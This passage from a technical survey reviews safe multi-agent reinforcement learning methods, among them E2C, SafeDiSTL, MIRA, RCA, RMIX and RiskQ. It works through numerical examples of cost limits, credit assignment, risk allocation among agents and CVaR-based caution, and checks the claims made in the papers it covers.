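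For example, robot 2 has one chance to cross a weak floor and takes it half the time. Crossing adds 1 to the team's cost, and the discount factor is 0.9. Robot 1, which is agent i in the bound, keeps its policy unchanged. If robot 2 raises its probability of crossing from 50% to 50.1%, the team's expected cost rises by 0.001. On the right-hand side, L is zero because robot 1 hasn't changed, ν is 180, and robot 2's KL divergence is 0.000002, so the bound on the rise is only 0.00036.

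If robot 2 goes to 51% instead, the cost rises by 0.01 and the bound allows 0.036, so the bound holds. Cost grows in proportion to the change in probability, but KL divergence grows with the square of that change. The penalty is therefore too small when the changes are small, and this family of methods relies on small changes. If the discount factor is zero, ν is also zero, and any increase in robot 2's risk breaks the bound.

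A correct version would compute L with all the new policies together. The agents could also update one at a time and measure the team's cost again after each update, but this would take far more data. E2C instead updates all agents from the same batch of episodes. Its training relies on the multiplier and the clipping rule and doesn't enforce the bound, so the gap removes E2C's theoretical support but doesn't affect the experimental results.

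### What the experiments compare

In the main experiments, teams of 6, 8 or 10 simulated rovers had to observe points of interest. A point counted only if three or four rovers observed it at the same time, and the team received its reward only at the end of the episode. Collisions incurred safety costs. Aydeniz and colleagues trained each method ten times, with either a team limit on these costs of between 20 and 75, depending on the task, or an equal share of that limit for each rover.

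These limits don't fit the paper's formal definition of cost. If the cost of a step is 0 or 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the discounted total cannot exceed 10, so a limit of 20 would have no effect. In the experiments, the limits presumably applied to undiscounted collision counts.

Both the team and per-agent versions of E2C earned about as much reward as unconstrained training, at roughly half the safety cost. This is evidence that having a safety limit helps, but not that sharing one does. However, the team version earned more reward than the per-agent version as the number of rovers grew, including in the hardest task, where ten rovers had to gather in groups of four.

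E2C with a team limit differs from the older constrained method in its shared limit and its novelty bonus. The experiments cover three of the four possible combinations of these two features.

| | Without novelty bonus | With novelty bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per-agent limits | tested | tested |
| Team limit | not tested | tested |

The top row shows the effect of the bonus alone. The test used six rovers, with two needed to observe each point, and a cost limit of only 2. Rovers without the bonus had slightly lower costs, meaning fewer collisions, but did much worse at the task. Rewarding random actions gave the worst performance, because the agents kept breaking the limit and their multipliers grew without bound.

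The right-hand column comes close to isolating the effect of the team limit, but the cost estimator also differs. Agents under the team limit learned from an estimator with joint information, while agents under per-agent limits learned from estimators with local information. Better estimates could explain some or all of the gain in the larger teams. Training agents under per-agent limits with joint-information estimators would settle this.

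The shared limit itself may also matter. When four rovers must gather at one point, most collisions are likely to occur among them. Equal per-agent limits would restrict these four while distant rovers left their allowances unused.

The team limit did not have an advantage in every task. In three smaller tasks, three cooperating agents faced an opponent that was also learning. In physical deception, where the agents must reach a landmark and keep the opponent away from it, all methods ended with similar rewards, but the team version of E2C reached them in about half as many training steps as the older constrained methods. In keep-away and predator-prey, the two versions of E2C did not differ significantly, although both were more reliable than the older methods. *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025), a short conference version, reports two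 tasks of this kind, and the team limit did better in one of them.

In these tasks, the novelty bonus also replaced the ordinary task reward, so the older methods were learning from a different reward. In the last two tests, agents control joints of the same simulated animal. The team version of E2C earned more reward at lower cost than the older methods there, but these tests can't separate the effects either, because individual and team limits are equivalent in them.

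No experiment has yet tested the team limit without the bonus. The evidence so far supports E2C as a whole, but it supports the team limit only as an addition to the bonus in large teams that need close cooperation.

### Who caused the violation?

With a single cost and a single multiplier, all agents receive the same penalty, whoever was at fault. Suppose each of ten rovers has an independent 10% chance of causing a cost of 1 in an episode. The joint cost averages 1, but each rover accounts for only a tenth of its variance. A careful rover is penalized whenever a teammate crashes. These undeserved penalties average out over many episodes, but they slow learning.

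When a team shares one safety limit, it can be hard to tell how much each agent contributed to a violation. This is the *credit assignment* problem, and collecting more data isn't always an efficient way to solve it. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three robots pushing a payload toward an obstacle. To get past it, one robot should push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. If all three receive equal blame, their corrections conflict and the payload gets stuck.

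MARL researchers had already studied the same problem for rewards. COMA, a method from 2018, compares what happened with what would have happened on average if one agent had acted differently and its teammates had done the same as before. Applied to a safety cost, agent i's share of the blame would be

Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(bᵢ | s) Q(s, bᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where Q is the expected cost after a joint action a in state s, a₋ᵢ stands for what the teammates did, and the sum runs over every action bᵢ that agent i could have taken. If the payload would have hit the obstacle whatever robot 3 did, robot 3's blame is zero. The weakness of this approach is that a neural network has to estimate Q, including for combinations of actions that the team has seldom tried.

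SafeDiSTL, the method of Zheng and colleagues, gets its information from the simulator instead. The designers write the shared rule as a safety margin, such as the distance between payload and obstacle minus the required clearance. The algorithm divides an episode's worst violation among its steps by assigning each step the amount by which it increases the worst violation so far. If the payload is too close by 0, 2, 1 and 5 centimetres on four successive steps, the algorithm assigns them 0, 2, 0 and 3, which add up to the worst violation of 5.

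The algorithm then divides each charge among the agents. It uses a simulator's equations to compute how much a slight change in each agent's action at that step would change the worst violation, including delayed effects such as a push whose consequences appear several steps later. If these sensitivities are 6, 3 and 1 for the three robots, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. A charge of 3 becomes costs of 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9, because the algorithm multiplies the shares by the number of agents to keep the average cost at 3. Each agent learns from its own cost, but the multiplier still depends on the undivided charge, so the team limit doesn't change.

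Zheng and colleagues tested SafeDiSTL on three tasks, with six training runs per method:

- Three robots push a package around one, two or three obstacles. A safe success means that the package reaches the goal without touching any of them.
- Four robots move through narrow passages to a shared destination and must stay close enough together to keep their communication network connected.
- Six agents control how much traffic enters a city centre, whose total number of vehicles must stay below a congestion limit.

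SafeDiSTL beat both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on the main measure in every task, but the methods differ in more than how they divide blame. In the package task, for instance, SafeDiSTL's agents share one neural network, while each agent in the two older methods has its own. Comparing SafeDiSTL with a variant that divides each charge equally is a fairer test of credit assignment. Zheng and colleagues ran this variant with two ways of updating the multiplier, and the table gives the better result for each task. For traffic, the table omits one variant on which the limit had almost no effect.

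| Task | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Equal division | SafeDiSTL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Package, one obstacle (safe success) | 7.0% | 5.6% | 35.6% |
| Package, two obstacles (safe success) | 4.5% | 4.1% | 16.2% |
| Package, three obstacles (safe success) | 2.2% | 0.6% | 3.5% |
| Connected navigation (safe success) | 32.8% | 2.6% | 43.9% |
| Traffic (trips, relative to unconstrained) | 42.5% | 78.6% | 71.4% |

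Dividing the blame according to sensitivity made a large difference with one or two obstacles and in navigation. Another equal-division variant, which penalized every unsafe step, reached 12% in navigation, far below SafeDiSTL. With three obstacles, every method nearly always failed, and SafeDiSTL kept the package clear in only 17% of episodes.

In the traffic task, equal division did at least as well as SafeDiSTL. It allowed more trips, and both methods cut the time the centre spent over its limit to at most 0.5% of the time under unconstrained training. The advantage over the two older methods in this task must therefore come from something other than credit assignment. Equal division may have done well because all six agents affect the centre in much the same way, by letting vehicles in, so equal blame is already close to correct.

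SafeDiSTL measures how strongly an action affects the violation but not in which direction. If one robot pushes the payload toward the obstacle and another pulls it away equally hard, they receive equal blame. The robot pulling away can still learn that the violation shrinks when it pulls harder, but its penalty is larger than it should be. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and that the divided costs don't give an unbiased estimate of how the policies should change. The method needs a simulator with usable derivatives, which are hard to obtain when robots collide with things, and nobody has yet reported results on physical robots. One could estimate the derivatives by making small changes to the actions and rerunning the simulation, but this takes extra computing time for every agent and every step.

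### From three robots to a thousand buildings

Credit assignment is easy if each agent's contribution can be measured separately. For example, when buildings draw electricity from a shared grid, their total use is the sum of their meter readings. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) use this structure to train much larger teams. They also assume that one agent's actions don't affect another agent's state, so the shared limit is the only link between the agents.

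Under these assumptions, given the shared multiplier λ, agent i can ignore its teammates and maximise its own reward minus λ times its consumption. The method trains each policy for a range of λ values by including λ among the policy's inputs, a technique called *state augmentation*. The multiplier keeps changing during operation, so a policy can alternate between actions in the right proportions, as the delivery robot did with its two routes.

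The agents still need to agree on the price without a central controller. Each agent i keeps its own copy, λᵢ, and first adjusts it by comparing its consumption vᵢ with an equal share of the team limit c:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + α(vᵢ − c/N)),

where N is the number of agents and α is a step size. It then moves its copy toward the average of its neighbours' copies, which is the *consensus* step. Suppose two buildings have a total limit of 8, and one uses 6 while the other uses 2. Both start with a price of 1, and α is 0.1. The first building raises its price to 1.2 and the second lowers its price to 0.8. If they then average the two, both return to 1, which is right because the team is exactly at its limit. Without averaging, the first building's price would keep rising as long as it used more than an equal share, even though the team as a whole was within its limit.

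Amaya-Corredor and colleagues prove that the copies stay close together. The disagreement is eventually at most

ρᴷ / (1 − ρᴷ) × ασ,

where K is the number of averaging rounds per step and σ measures how much consumption varies between agents. The number ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for better-connected networks. With ρ = 0.9, one round gives a bound of 9ασ and ten rounds give about 0.5ασ. Under further assumptions, including that consumption responds smoothly to the price, a small disagreement also means a small violation of the limit. That second bound includes an allowance for imperfectly trained policies, which grows in proportion to the number of agents.

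The experiments simulated seven buildings with solar panels and batteries, two of which had twice the demand of the others. Average grid use had to stay below 27% of peak demand. With consensus, the buildings met the limit and satisfied their demand. Without it, they also met the limit, but only by postponing some of their demand forever, and the prices of the two high-demand buildings rose to the maximum the software allowed.

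In the same setting, only seven of 414 combinations of fixed penalty weights for grid use and unmet demand met the limit without a backlog that kept growing.

A central controller with perfect information achieved almost the same results as the distributed version. Over ten paired runs, both always met the limit, and the distributed version's energy costs were 0.09% higher on average. However, the distributed version settled on a price of about 1.5, while the central one settled on about 2.1. Because such different prices led to nearly identical behaviour, this test is weak evidence about how closely agents need to agree in a system that is more sensitive to the price.

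Training the method took 27 minutes on a 16-core processor and produced two policies, one for each type of building, which controlled systems of up to 1,000 agents without retraining. Execution time grew linearly with the number of agents. According to Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, earlier constrained methods for agents that affect each other's states had handled at most 20 agents, and constrained cooperative learning is computationally intractable in general. A method for very large teams therefore has to exploit special structure in the problem.

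The search robots in the damaged building don't have this structure, because one robot can change another's state by blocking, hitting or burying it. Agreeing on a price wouldn't prevent a collision in a doorway. Consensus would suit robots linked only by a shared charging station. The limit also applies to a long-run average, so it allows temporary peaks, which would be acceptable for electricity bills but not for a floor that collapses under too much weight.

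*Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) returns to per-agent limits, but for agents that do affect their neighbours. Each agent has its own multiplier, and its policy depends on the states and policies of nearby agents. Agents exchange multipliers and policy parameters only with immediate neighbours and keep running estimates of everyone else's, so they don't have to broadcast information they might want to keep private. In a simulated wireless network, the method outperformed earlier algorithms.

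Dai and colleagues prove that training approaches a point where small changes to the policies or multipliers bring no further improvement, but this point need not be the best joint policy. Ignoring distant agents also introduces an error. If policies depend only on immediate neighbours, the bound on this error shrinks in proportion to γ^(κ+1), where κ sets how far away an agent still gathers information. With γ = 0.9, this factor is 0.53 at κ = 5 and 0.11 at κ = 20. At κ = 20, however, each agent needs reward information from up to 22 links away, which in many networks would include every agent.

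## Dividing a permitted amount of risk among agents

The buildings with a common electricity limit agreed on a price for using the grid. A team can treat its permitted probability of failure the same way, as a scarce resource with a price. The team limit on the chance of any failure is also called a *joint chance constraint*. It is awkward to plan with, because whether one agent's plan is acceptable depends on the plans of all the others. Ono and Williams therefore give each agent its own limit. If S is the team's permitted probability, Fᵢ the event that agent i fails and Δᵢ that agent's limit, Boole's inequality guarantees that the team meets the joint constraint whenever

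Pr(Fᵢ) ≤ Δᵢ for every agent i, and Δ₁ + … + Δₙ ≤ S.

This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, especially when failures coincide. If ten robots all fail when a shared radio mast goes down, which happens 5% of the time, and never fail otherwise, the chance that at least one fails is 5%, but their individual chances of failure add up to 50%.

### Unequal shares

The condition does not determine how large each agent's share should be. Suppose the total permitted risk is 5%, agent 1 gains 100√Δ₁ from its share Δ₁, and agent 2 gains 50√Δ₂ from its share Δ₂. Each additional unit of risk then adds less gain than the one before. The marginal gain, or gain per unit of additional risk, is 50/√Δ₁ for agent 1 and 25/√Δ₂ for agent 2.

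| Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share | Total gain | Marginal gain, agent 1 | Marginal gain, agent 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 23.7 | 316 | 158 |
| 4% | 1% | 25.0 | 250 | 250 |
| 5% | 0% | 22.4 | 224 | unlimited |

If a tenth of a percentage point of risk is moved from agent 2 to agent 1 under the equal split, agent 2 loses about 0.16 and agent 1 gains about 0.32. Further transfers raise the total until the agents' marginal gains are equal, which happens when agent 1 has 4% and agent 2 has 1%. Giving agent 1 all the risk is worse than splitting it equally, because agent 2 gains a lot from its first small amount of risk.

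Ono and Williams illustrate the same idea with two aircraft fighting a forest fire. A tanker drops water while a second aircraft observes the fire, and the mission fails if either is lost. Both work better at low altitude, where flying is more dangerous, but the tanker benefits more. In the best plan, the tanker therefore flies low while the observer stays high.

### A market for risk

A central planner could find the best split directly only if it knew how much each agent gains from risk. Ono and Williams's method, Market-based Iterative Risk Allocation (MIRA), needs only each agent's response to a price. A central program announces a price p per unit of risk, and each agent picks the share Δᵢ that maximises its gain minus pΔᵢ. The program raises the price if the agents together ask for more than S and lowers it if they ask for less. In the example, the best share at price p is (50/p)² for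 agent 1 and (25/p)² for agent 2.

| Price | Agent 1's demand | Agent 2's demand | Total | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 6.25% | 1.56% | 7.81% | raise the price |
| 300 | 2.78% | 0.69% | 3.47% | lower the price |
| 250 | 4% | 1% | 5% | stop |

The final price equals each agent's marginal gain from additional risk, so it leads to the best split even though neither agent knows the other's formula. This price is the multiplier from the earlier sections, applied to a probability instead of an expected cost.

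Economists call this process tâtonnement. In its classical form, the price changes in proportion to excess demand. This method is slow and is certain to converge only under restrictive conditions. MIRA instead looks for the price at which excess demand is zero using Brent's method, a standard root-finding procedure, which works whenever total demand changes continuously with the price. In simulations with eight agents, MIRA took 37.5 seconds on average, compared with 318.5 seconds for a central planner and 797.8 seconds for the classical price rule. These times exclude communication delays, which would slow the two market methods.

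The same researchers proved in a second paper (Williams and Ono, 2010, *Decentralized chance-constrained finite-horizon*) that the method gives exactly the same plan as central optimisation when random disturbances follow a normal distribution. Setting the price typically took less than 0.1% of the computing time. As with the buildings, the agents may affect each other only through the total risk, so the method does not apply to robots that might collide. Agents must also report their demands honestly, which is a reasonable assumption if one designer programs them all.

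Designers who also want an individual limit can cap an agent's demand. In the example, a 3% cap protects agent 1, leaves the remaining 2% for agent 2, and lowers the total gain only slightly, from 25 to 24.4.

### When no price works

Continuous demand is a strong assumption for robots that choose between a few separate routes. Suppose two identical robots can each take a safe route of length 10 or a route of length 6 with a 4% risk, and the permitted total risk is again 5%. One robot could take the short route within this limit. But both will take it if the price of risk is below 1 per percentage point, which brings the total to 8%, and both will avoid it if the price is higher. Exactly one robot takes the short route only if the price is exactly 1 and the planner breaks the tie.

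*Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) adapts the market to such problems. The agents move between waypoints, and neural networks trained on the agents' experience estimate the length and risk of each connection. "Risk" here is a cost that builds up near obstacles, so the limit applies to a sum of costs, not a probability. The planner searches for collision-free paths with the shortest total length. It first divides the risk limit equally among the agents, then reallocates the shares when an agent can't find a path within its own.

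EQUIRIS and WALRIS are two methods that have been tested for reallocating risk among agents. EQUIRIS computes the safest path for every agent, takes surplus risk from agents that can manage with less, and gives the others just enough for their safest path. It takes the surplus in a fixed order, without checking which transfer would shorten the paths most. WALRIS sets a price on risk. At each price, every agent considers keeping its share or changing it by 5% of the total, and picks the path with the lowest sum of length and risk multiplied by the price. After up to 20 price changes, the planner uses the best allocation it found within the risk limit.

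The tests covered 1,500 problems with five or ten agents, on a flat map and in four simulated indoor scenes. The limits ranged from the risk of the safest joint plan to the risk of the shortest one. At the tightest limit, EQUIRIS succeeded in 74% of problems on the map and 76% in the indoor scenes, and WALRIS succeeded more often. With slightly looser limits, both nearly always succeeded, and WALRIS found shorter paths when the limit allowed more risk.

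In a separate comparison, a fixed equal split failed on every problem at every limit because some agents needed more than an equal share. The starting split made almost no difference as long as the planner could change it later. Neither version of the method is guaranteed to find an acceptable plan when one exists, or to find the shortest one. Parimi and Williams suggest lowering the total permitted risk if a plan is too dangerous for one agent. That would also restrict every other agent, whereas an individual cap would address the problem directly.

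### When bad luck averages out

In some missions, the risk is a low team score rather than the loss of a robot. Ponda, Johnson and How (2012), in *Distributed Chance-Constrained Task Allocation for Autonomous Multi-Agent Teams*, consider drones that search for and track targets when speeds and task durations are uncertain. The team's score is the sum of the drones' scores. The planner maximizes the score y that the team will exceed with probability at least 1 − ε.

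To divide this problem, each drone judges a possible list of tasks by the score it would fall short of with probability εᵢ. It estimates that score by simulating the list many times. With 1,000 simulations and εᵢ = 20%, for example, it uses the 200th-lowest score. The drones then use these estimates to bid for tasks.

Boole's inequality would be the wrong tool for choosing εᵢ, because a poor result for one drone can be offset by a good result for another. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, and all drones use the same risk level, the correct level is

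εᵢ = Φ(C · Φ⁻¹(ε)), with C = √(σ₁² + … + σₙ²) / (σ₁ + … + σₙ).

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of drone i's score, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For four identical drones, C is ½, so a team risk of 5% allows each drone a risk of about 20.5%. Under a joint chance constraint on failures, the four drones would instead have to split the 5%.

C also depends on how unevenly the uncertainty is spread across the team. If one drone has a standard deviation of 9 and the other three have 1, C rises to 0.76 and the individual risk falls to about 10.5%, because the total now depends mainly on one drone and there is less averaging. If all the uncertainty came from a single drone, C would be 1 and that drone's risk would equal the team's.

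Equal risk levels are one of infinitely many choices that match a given team risk. If the drones' task lists were already fixed, every such choice would guarantee the same team score. The division matters because it affects which tasks the drones choose. A drone with a high risk level is more willing to accept tasks with large but uncertain rewards. Ponda, Johnson and How proposed several strategies for uniform and mixed teams in *Risk allocation strategies for distributed chance-constrained task allocation* (2013). These strategies use knowledge of each agent's score distribution, and the researchers reported better results than with earlier rules of thumb.

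This method depends on the agents failing independently. If the same headwind slows all four identical drones equally, they all miss their targets together, and the team's true risk is 20.5% instead of 5%. Shared causes of failure make this method's limit too loose, which is more dangerous than the unnecessarily strict limit they produce with Boole's inequality.

### How bad the bad cases are

A chance constraint limits how often a cost exceeds a threshold, but not by how much. Suppose a team may exceed a cost of 10 in at most 5% of its runs. A joint policy with a cost of 11 in the worst 5% of runs satisfies this constraint, and so does one with a cost of 1,000. The constraint may even encourage extreme costs, because once a run has exceeded the threshold, any further cost in that run has no effect on whether the policy satisfies the constraint.

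Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the size of the bad cases. Let Z be the team's total cost and δ the fraction of worst cases to consider. The *value at risk*, VaR, is the cost at which that fraction begins, and CVaR is the average cost from there on:

CVaR_δ(Z) = E[Z | Z ≥ VaR_δ(Z)].

The CVaR at 5% is 11 for the first policy above and 1,000 for the second. The formula is exact for costs that vary continuously, but it can be wrong for other costs. For example, if a cost is 100 in 2% of runs and 0 in the rest, the worst 5% consists of those 2% and another 3% with no cost, so the CVaR is 40. The formula would give 2, the average over all runs, because the VaR is 0 and every run has a cost of at least 0.

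To limit a team's CVaR, it helps to know which agents are responsible for it. Gautier, Rigter and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Constrained Planning for Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Resources*, borrowed a measure from finance for this purpose. The *risk contribution* of agent i is its own average cost in the cases that are bad for the team:

RCᵢ = E[Zᵢ | Z ≥ VaR_δ(Z)].

The contributions always add up to the team's CVaR, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

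In their example, two agents have independent, normally distributed costs with means of 0 and 3. The team's CVaR at 5% is 8.8, made up of 2.9 from agent 1 and 5.9 from agent 2. The paper prints a variance of 2 for each agent, but these figures match a *standard deviation* of 2. The team's standard deviation is then √(2² + 2²) = 2.83, and the worst 5% of a normal distribution lies on average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean:

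3 + 2.06 × 2.83 = 8.8.

With a variance of 2, the result would have been 7.1. The 5.8 above the team's mean is split equally among the agents because their costs vary equally. In general, when costs are independent and normally distributed, each agent's share is proportional to the variance of its cost, so an agent with twice the standard deviation of another adds four times as much.

Measured separately, the two agents have CVaRs of 4.1 and 7.1. These add up to 11.2, which is more than the team's CVaR, because the agents' worst cases rarely coincide. A planner would therefore be too strict if it limited each agent's own CVaR so that the two limits added up to the team's limit.

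### Lowering one contribution at a time

Gautier and colleagues use risk contributions to plan for agents that draw on a shared resource and don't otherwise affect each other. Their algorithm, RCA, works as follows:

1. Each agent plans for the highest reward and ignores the cost.
2. The algorithm simulates the team and estimates VaR, CVaR and every agent's risk contribution.
3. If the CVaR is below the limit, the algorithm stops.
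4. Otherwise, it selects the agent with the highest risk contribution relative to its expected reward and lowers that agent's target by a small step.
5. The selected agent finds the most rewarding policy that meets the target, and the algorithm returns to step 2.

The difficulty is in step 5. Whether a run is bad for the team depends on everyone's costs, and considering all of them together would make planning impractical for large teams. RCA therefore treats the teammates' costs as constants, equal to their latest risk contributions. A run counts as bad for agent j if its own cost is at least

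β = VaR − (sum of the other agents' risk contributions).

In the example above, VaR is 7.7, so β for agent 2 is 7.7 − 2.9 = 4.8. Agent 2's cost exceeds 4.8 in about 18% of runs. Its average cost in those runs is close to 5.9, which matches its true risk contribution well.

In very large teams, the approximation only limits each agent's expected cost. With 1,000 independent agents whose costs have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the team's CVaR is about 66 above its VaR, while each agent's risk contribution is 10.3. This puts β at about −56, so every run counts as bad. Little is lost in this case because 10.3 is close to 10, but the method no longer rewards an agent for avoiding its own extreme costs.

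The first test domain was a maze representing the surface of Mars, where agents earn rewards by reaching task locations. An ordinary move uses none of the shared resource but goes in the intended direction only 40% of the time. A careful move uses one unit and succeeds 95% of the time. On a 5-by-5 grid, two agents had ten steps and a CVaR limit of 5 units. Both RCA and a method that planned for the agents jointly met the limit. RCA earned slightly more reward, probably because the joint method ran with a coarser stopping rule to save time. Only RCA could solve larger problems within 5,000 seconds.

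The second domain was an advertising campaign with up to 1,000 agents, each trying to persuade one customer to buy a product. Each customer had 15 possible levels of interest, and the agent chose among five marketing actions, the more effective of which cost more. RCA kept the CVaR of total spending within the limit for every team size and budget. Larger budgets led to more sales. They also shortened planning times, because the algorithm first plans without regard to cost and has less to correct when the budget is larger.

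These results show that RCA can meet its limit at a scale where joint planning is impossible. The quality of its plans is less clear, since Gautier and colleagues could compare it with a near-optimal method only in the smallest mazes. The planning step also relies on the robots' costs being independent, because it treats teammates' costs as constants. If one collapsing floor can destroy several robots, their risk contributions still add up to the CVaR, but the planning step would miss the correlation between their costs.

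### Two gambles that cancel out

Making every agent cautious does not always remove the need for such calculations. In a simple example of why, two agents can each take a sure payment of 0.5 or gamble on the weather, which is equally likely to be wet or dry. Agent 1's gamble pays 3 if it is wet and −1 if it is dry, and agent 2's pays −1 if it is wet and 3 if it is dry.

| Choices | Team's total if wet | Team's total if dry | Worst result |
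| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both take the sure payment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only agent 1 gambles | 3.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only agent 2 gambles | −0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Both gamble | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An agent that judges each option by the average of the worst half of its outcomes values the sure payment at 0.5 and the gamble at −1, and therefore takes the sure payment. Two such agents always get 1 in total, but two agents that gamble always get 2, so a cautious team would choose both gambles.

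Giving both agents the team's objective isn't always enough. If they start with the sure payments and change their choices one at a time, the first to gamble lowers the team's worst result from 1 to −0.5. Training that accepts only improvements would reject that change and keep the sure payments. The agents have to switch at the same time, or at least try gambling together.

Individual caution gives the team some protection if risk is measured by CVaR, because the team's average loss in its worst cases can't exceed the sum of the agents' average losses in their own worst cases. VaR gives no such guarantee. If two agents each have an independent 4% chance of a loss, each has a VaR of zero at the 5% level, but the team has a 7.8% chance of a loss, so its VaR is above zero.

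### RMIX

Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to make learning teams cautious. Many such teams use *value factorisation*. Each agent has a network that scores its own possible actions, and during training a mixing network combines the scores of the chosen actions into an estimate of the team's return. If a higher individual score never lowers the team's estimate, agents can act separately after training, each choosing its top-scoring action, and the resulting joint action will still have the highest estimate.

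*RMIX* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) replaces the expected returns in this arrangement with CVaR. Because low returns are the bad cases, CVaR here is the average of the lowest fraction α of returns. Each agent learns a distribution of possible returns for every action and picks the action with the highest CVaR. Another network adjusts α at each step by comparing the agent's current return distribution with its history. At α = 1 the agent averages over all returns and is risk-neutral, and lower values make it more cautious.

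RMIX outperformed nine earlier methods in six battle scenarios from the video game StarCraft II. In one scenario with a narrow corridor, it began to settle on a good policy after 5 million training steps, while a method designed for exploration needed more than 7 million. Versions with a fixed α also beat the standard risk-neutral method in the two scenarios where Qiu and colleagues tested them.

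The measure of success was the share of battles won, which doesn't show how bad the worst battles were. Qiu and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the gains. Learning methods of this kind tend to overestimate returns, and averaging only the low cases counteracts this, so part of the improvement may have come from better estimates.

Cautious agents did not always protect themselves, either. In one recorded game, an agent with α = 0.3 drew many enemies away and died, and its teammates then won. This can happen because the agents share a team reward.

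More importantly, Qiu and colleagues state that the mixing network's output isn't the team's CVaR. It combines individual CVaRs, possibly with a different α for each agent, and training fits the result to the expected team reward. Nothing in the method ensures that the agents choose the joint action with the best CVaR for the team.

### RiskQ and its consistency condition

Shen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *RiskQ*, turned the missing property into an explicit requirement. Let ψ be a risk measure, such as CVaR at a fixed level, Z(a) the distribution of the team's return after joint action a, and Zᵢ(aᵢ) the distribution that agent i has learned for its own action. The condition is

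argmaxₐ ψ[Z(a)] = (argmax ψ[Z₁(a₁)], …, argmax ψ[Zₙ(aₙ)]),

where argmax means the action with the highest value. In words, if every agent picks its own best action under ψ, the result must be the team's best joint action under ψ. Shen and colleagues call this the risk-sensitive individual-global-max principle. They show that RMIX satisfies it only when ψ is the ordinary average, and that DRIMA, another risk-sensitive method, can violate it for CVaR.

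Adding the agents' returns doesn't solve the problem, because the median of a sum, for instance, is generally not the sum of the medians. RiskQ instead adds *quantiles*, the values below which a given share of outcomes falls. If θᵢ(ω) is the quantile of agent i's distribution at share ω, the team's quantile is

θ(ω) = k₁θ₁(ω) + … + kₙθₙ(ω), with weights kᵢ ≥ 0.

The team's 10th percentile is thus a weighted sum of the agents' 10th percentiles. CVaR is an average of quantiles, so the team's CVaR is the same weighted sum of the agents' CVaRs. Each agent can maximise its own term separately, as long as the weights don't depend on the actions. The same holds for VaR and other measures that average quantiles with fixed weights.

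This guarantees consistency with RiskQ's model of the team's returns, but the model may be wrong. Adding quantiles in this way is correct for a sum of payments only if the agents have good and bad luck at the same time. For the two gambles, it would combine −1 with −1 and 3 with 3, giving a team result of −2 or 6 when the true result is always 2.

Training uses only the team's reward, so the agents' learned distributions don't have to match their own payments. Even so, no choice of distributions fits all four rows of the table. If each worst result were a sum of one term per agent, the worst results for the two rows where the agents choose alike would have the same total as those for the two rows where they differ, but the totals are 3 and −1. RiskQ might still learn to take both gambles, depending on which combinations the agents try during training, but its theorem doesn't guarantee this.

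Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the model is restrictive. They built three more flexible versions, which performed worse in two StarCraft scenarios, so the restriction apparently did little harm there.

The main experiments compared RiskQ with risk-neutral methods, RMIX and DRIMA:

- Two agents had to reach a goal together without falling off a cliff, which cost 100 points. RiskQ achieved the best possible return on both maps.
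- Two cars had to travel together and could crash if they drove too fast. RiskQ earned the highest return and was the quickest to reach zero crashes, although it didn't optimise the number of crashes directly.
- In StarCraft battles made riskier by erratic teammates or extra penalties, RiskQ had the highest win rates. In standard battles it was usually among the best methods.

Shen and colleagues also gave about half of the agents a different risk measure from the rest, and performance dropped sharply. They take this as evidence for the consistency condition. But agents with different risk measures also have different goals, which could hurt performance under any method. The crash results are the most direct evidence on safety, since the other results are average returns and win rates.

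RMIX and RiskQ maximise a cautious version of the reward but don't enforce a stated limit, while RCA maximises the ordinary reward and keeps the CVaR of a separate cost below a ceiling. Designers who need to guarantee a particular level of risk can't do so just by making the agents more cautious.

### Caution about a mistaken model

Later work has extended the consistency condition to other settings. *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to small local power grids and combines it with a method that trains policies directly. In *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) consider the risk that the environment's rules differ from those in training. They aim for agents that perform well under the worst plausible rules.

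Having each agent act cautiously on its own fails here too. In an example by Qu and colleagues, two agents each choose action 1 or 2, and either of two models of the environment may be correct.

| Joint action | Team's return, model 1 | Team's return, model 2 | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (1, 2) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (2, 1) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (2, 2) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

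Each return is the sum of the two agents' individual scores. Agent 1's worst-case scores are 0 for action 1 and 0.1 for action 2, so it chooses action 2. Agent 2's are 0.5 and 0.4, so it chooses action 1. Their joint action, (2, 1), has a worst-case return of 0.6, although two other joint actions guarantee 0.7. The agents miss these better options because each prepares for the model that is worst for its own score.

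To fix this, Qu and colleagues have all agents use the same worst-case model, chosen for its effect on the team. Their theorem selects a model that is worst for the team's best cautious joint action, which isn't quite enough. Both models are equally bad for (1, 1), so the theorem could select model 1, and the agents would then choose (2, 1) again. The shared model has to be the worst one for every joint action at once, here with returns of 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. Such a model exists under the paper's assumption that the environment's response to each joint action can vary separately.

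The method changes the target that the networks learn to predict. One version assumes that, with probability ρ, the next step has the worst possible outcome, a value of zero. This is equivalent to ordinary training with the discount factor γ reduced to γ(1 − ρ). Another version allows for any set of rules within a certain distance of those in the training environment.

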